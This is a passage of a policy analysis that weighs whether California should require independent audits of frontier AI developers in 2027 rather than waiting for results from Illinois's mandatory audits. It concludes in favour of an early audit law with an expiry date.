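The questions about waiting would have shown that the doctor of 1965 was making an excuse, because much of the evidence had already arrived. In 2024, Newsom had a good answer about who would gather the evidence, but a poor one about what would change his mind. The questions about haste would have shown by 1960 that the missile gap was a false alarm, because better searches were failing to find the missiles. Barnett admits that nobody can see the point of no return, so he cannot fully answer the third question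 about haste. He can still answer it in part by tracking measurable things, such as the cost of training.

A poor answer shows what the person making the claim still needs to find out and how much a government should risk on the claim in the meantime, but it doesn't prove the claim false.

### Should California make outside audits compulsory?

In his 18 September order, Newsom asked officials to consider requiring independent checks on frontier developers. For now, California has a voluntary scheme for approved auditors, and the disclosures required by SB 53 come mostly from the companies themselves. Moses argues that such reports understate the dangers and leave out important information. Someone who agrees with AEI that transparency is the right starting point might still want to see how the current rules work before adding audits.

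The most useful evidence for that person would be whether outside auditors find serious problems that companies have missed or left out. Illinois's mandatory audits will start to provide some of this evidence in 2028. If California waited for a year of results and passed a law in 2029, the law would normally take effect in January 2030, two years later than one passed in 2027.

California could probably still order audits in 2030. A federal Justice Department task force is targeting the state's AI laws, and a court or Congress could restrict what the state may do, but an early law would face the same risks.

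Waiting could forfeit the chance to check companies before they rely on AI systems to do most of their research. The AI Futures Project forecasts this shift for 2027, though its record is mixed. Outsiders can watch for the shift with measures such as METR's, but these depend heavily on what companies choose to share, which is a reason for audits.

Auditing firms would gain if California rushed to require audits, and so might large developers, which can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals. The state could reduce the large developers' advantage by keeping SB 53's high revenue threshold. Firms that earn money from audits should not write the audit rules.

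Neither side has a complete case, but the answers favour passing an audit requirement in 2027. Waiting for Illinois would take longer than the forecasts allow. If the forecasts prove wrong, the state will have required some unnecessary audits, but it can end the requirement, and an expiry date would make that easier. California is due to publish its criteria for approving auditors in May 2027, so the requirement could take effect soon afterwards without relying on unvetted auditors.

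The case for a fixed safety standard that every model must meet before release is weaker for now. A badly chosen standard could block useful models or approve dangerous ones, and the first audits would help legislators write a better one. The state could specify in the audit law which findings would lead it to set a standard and the date by which it would decide, neither of which Newsom specified in his veto message.
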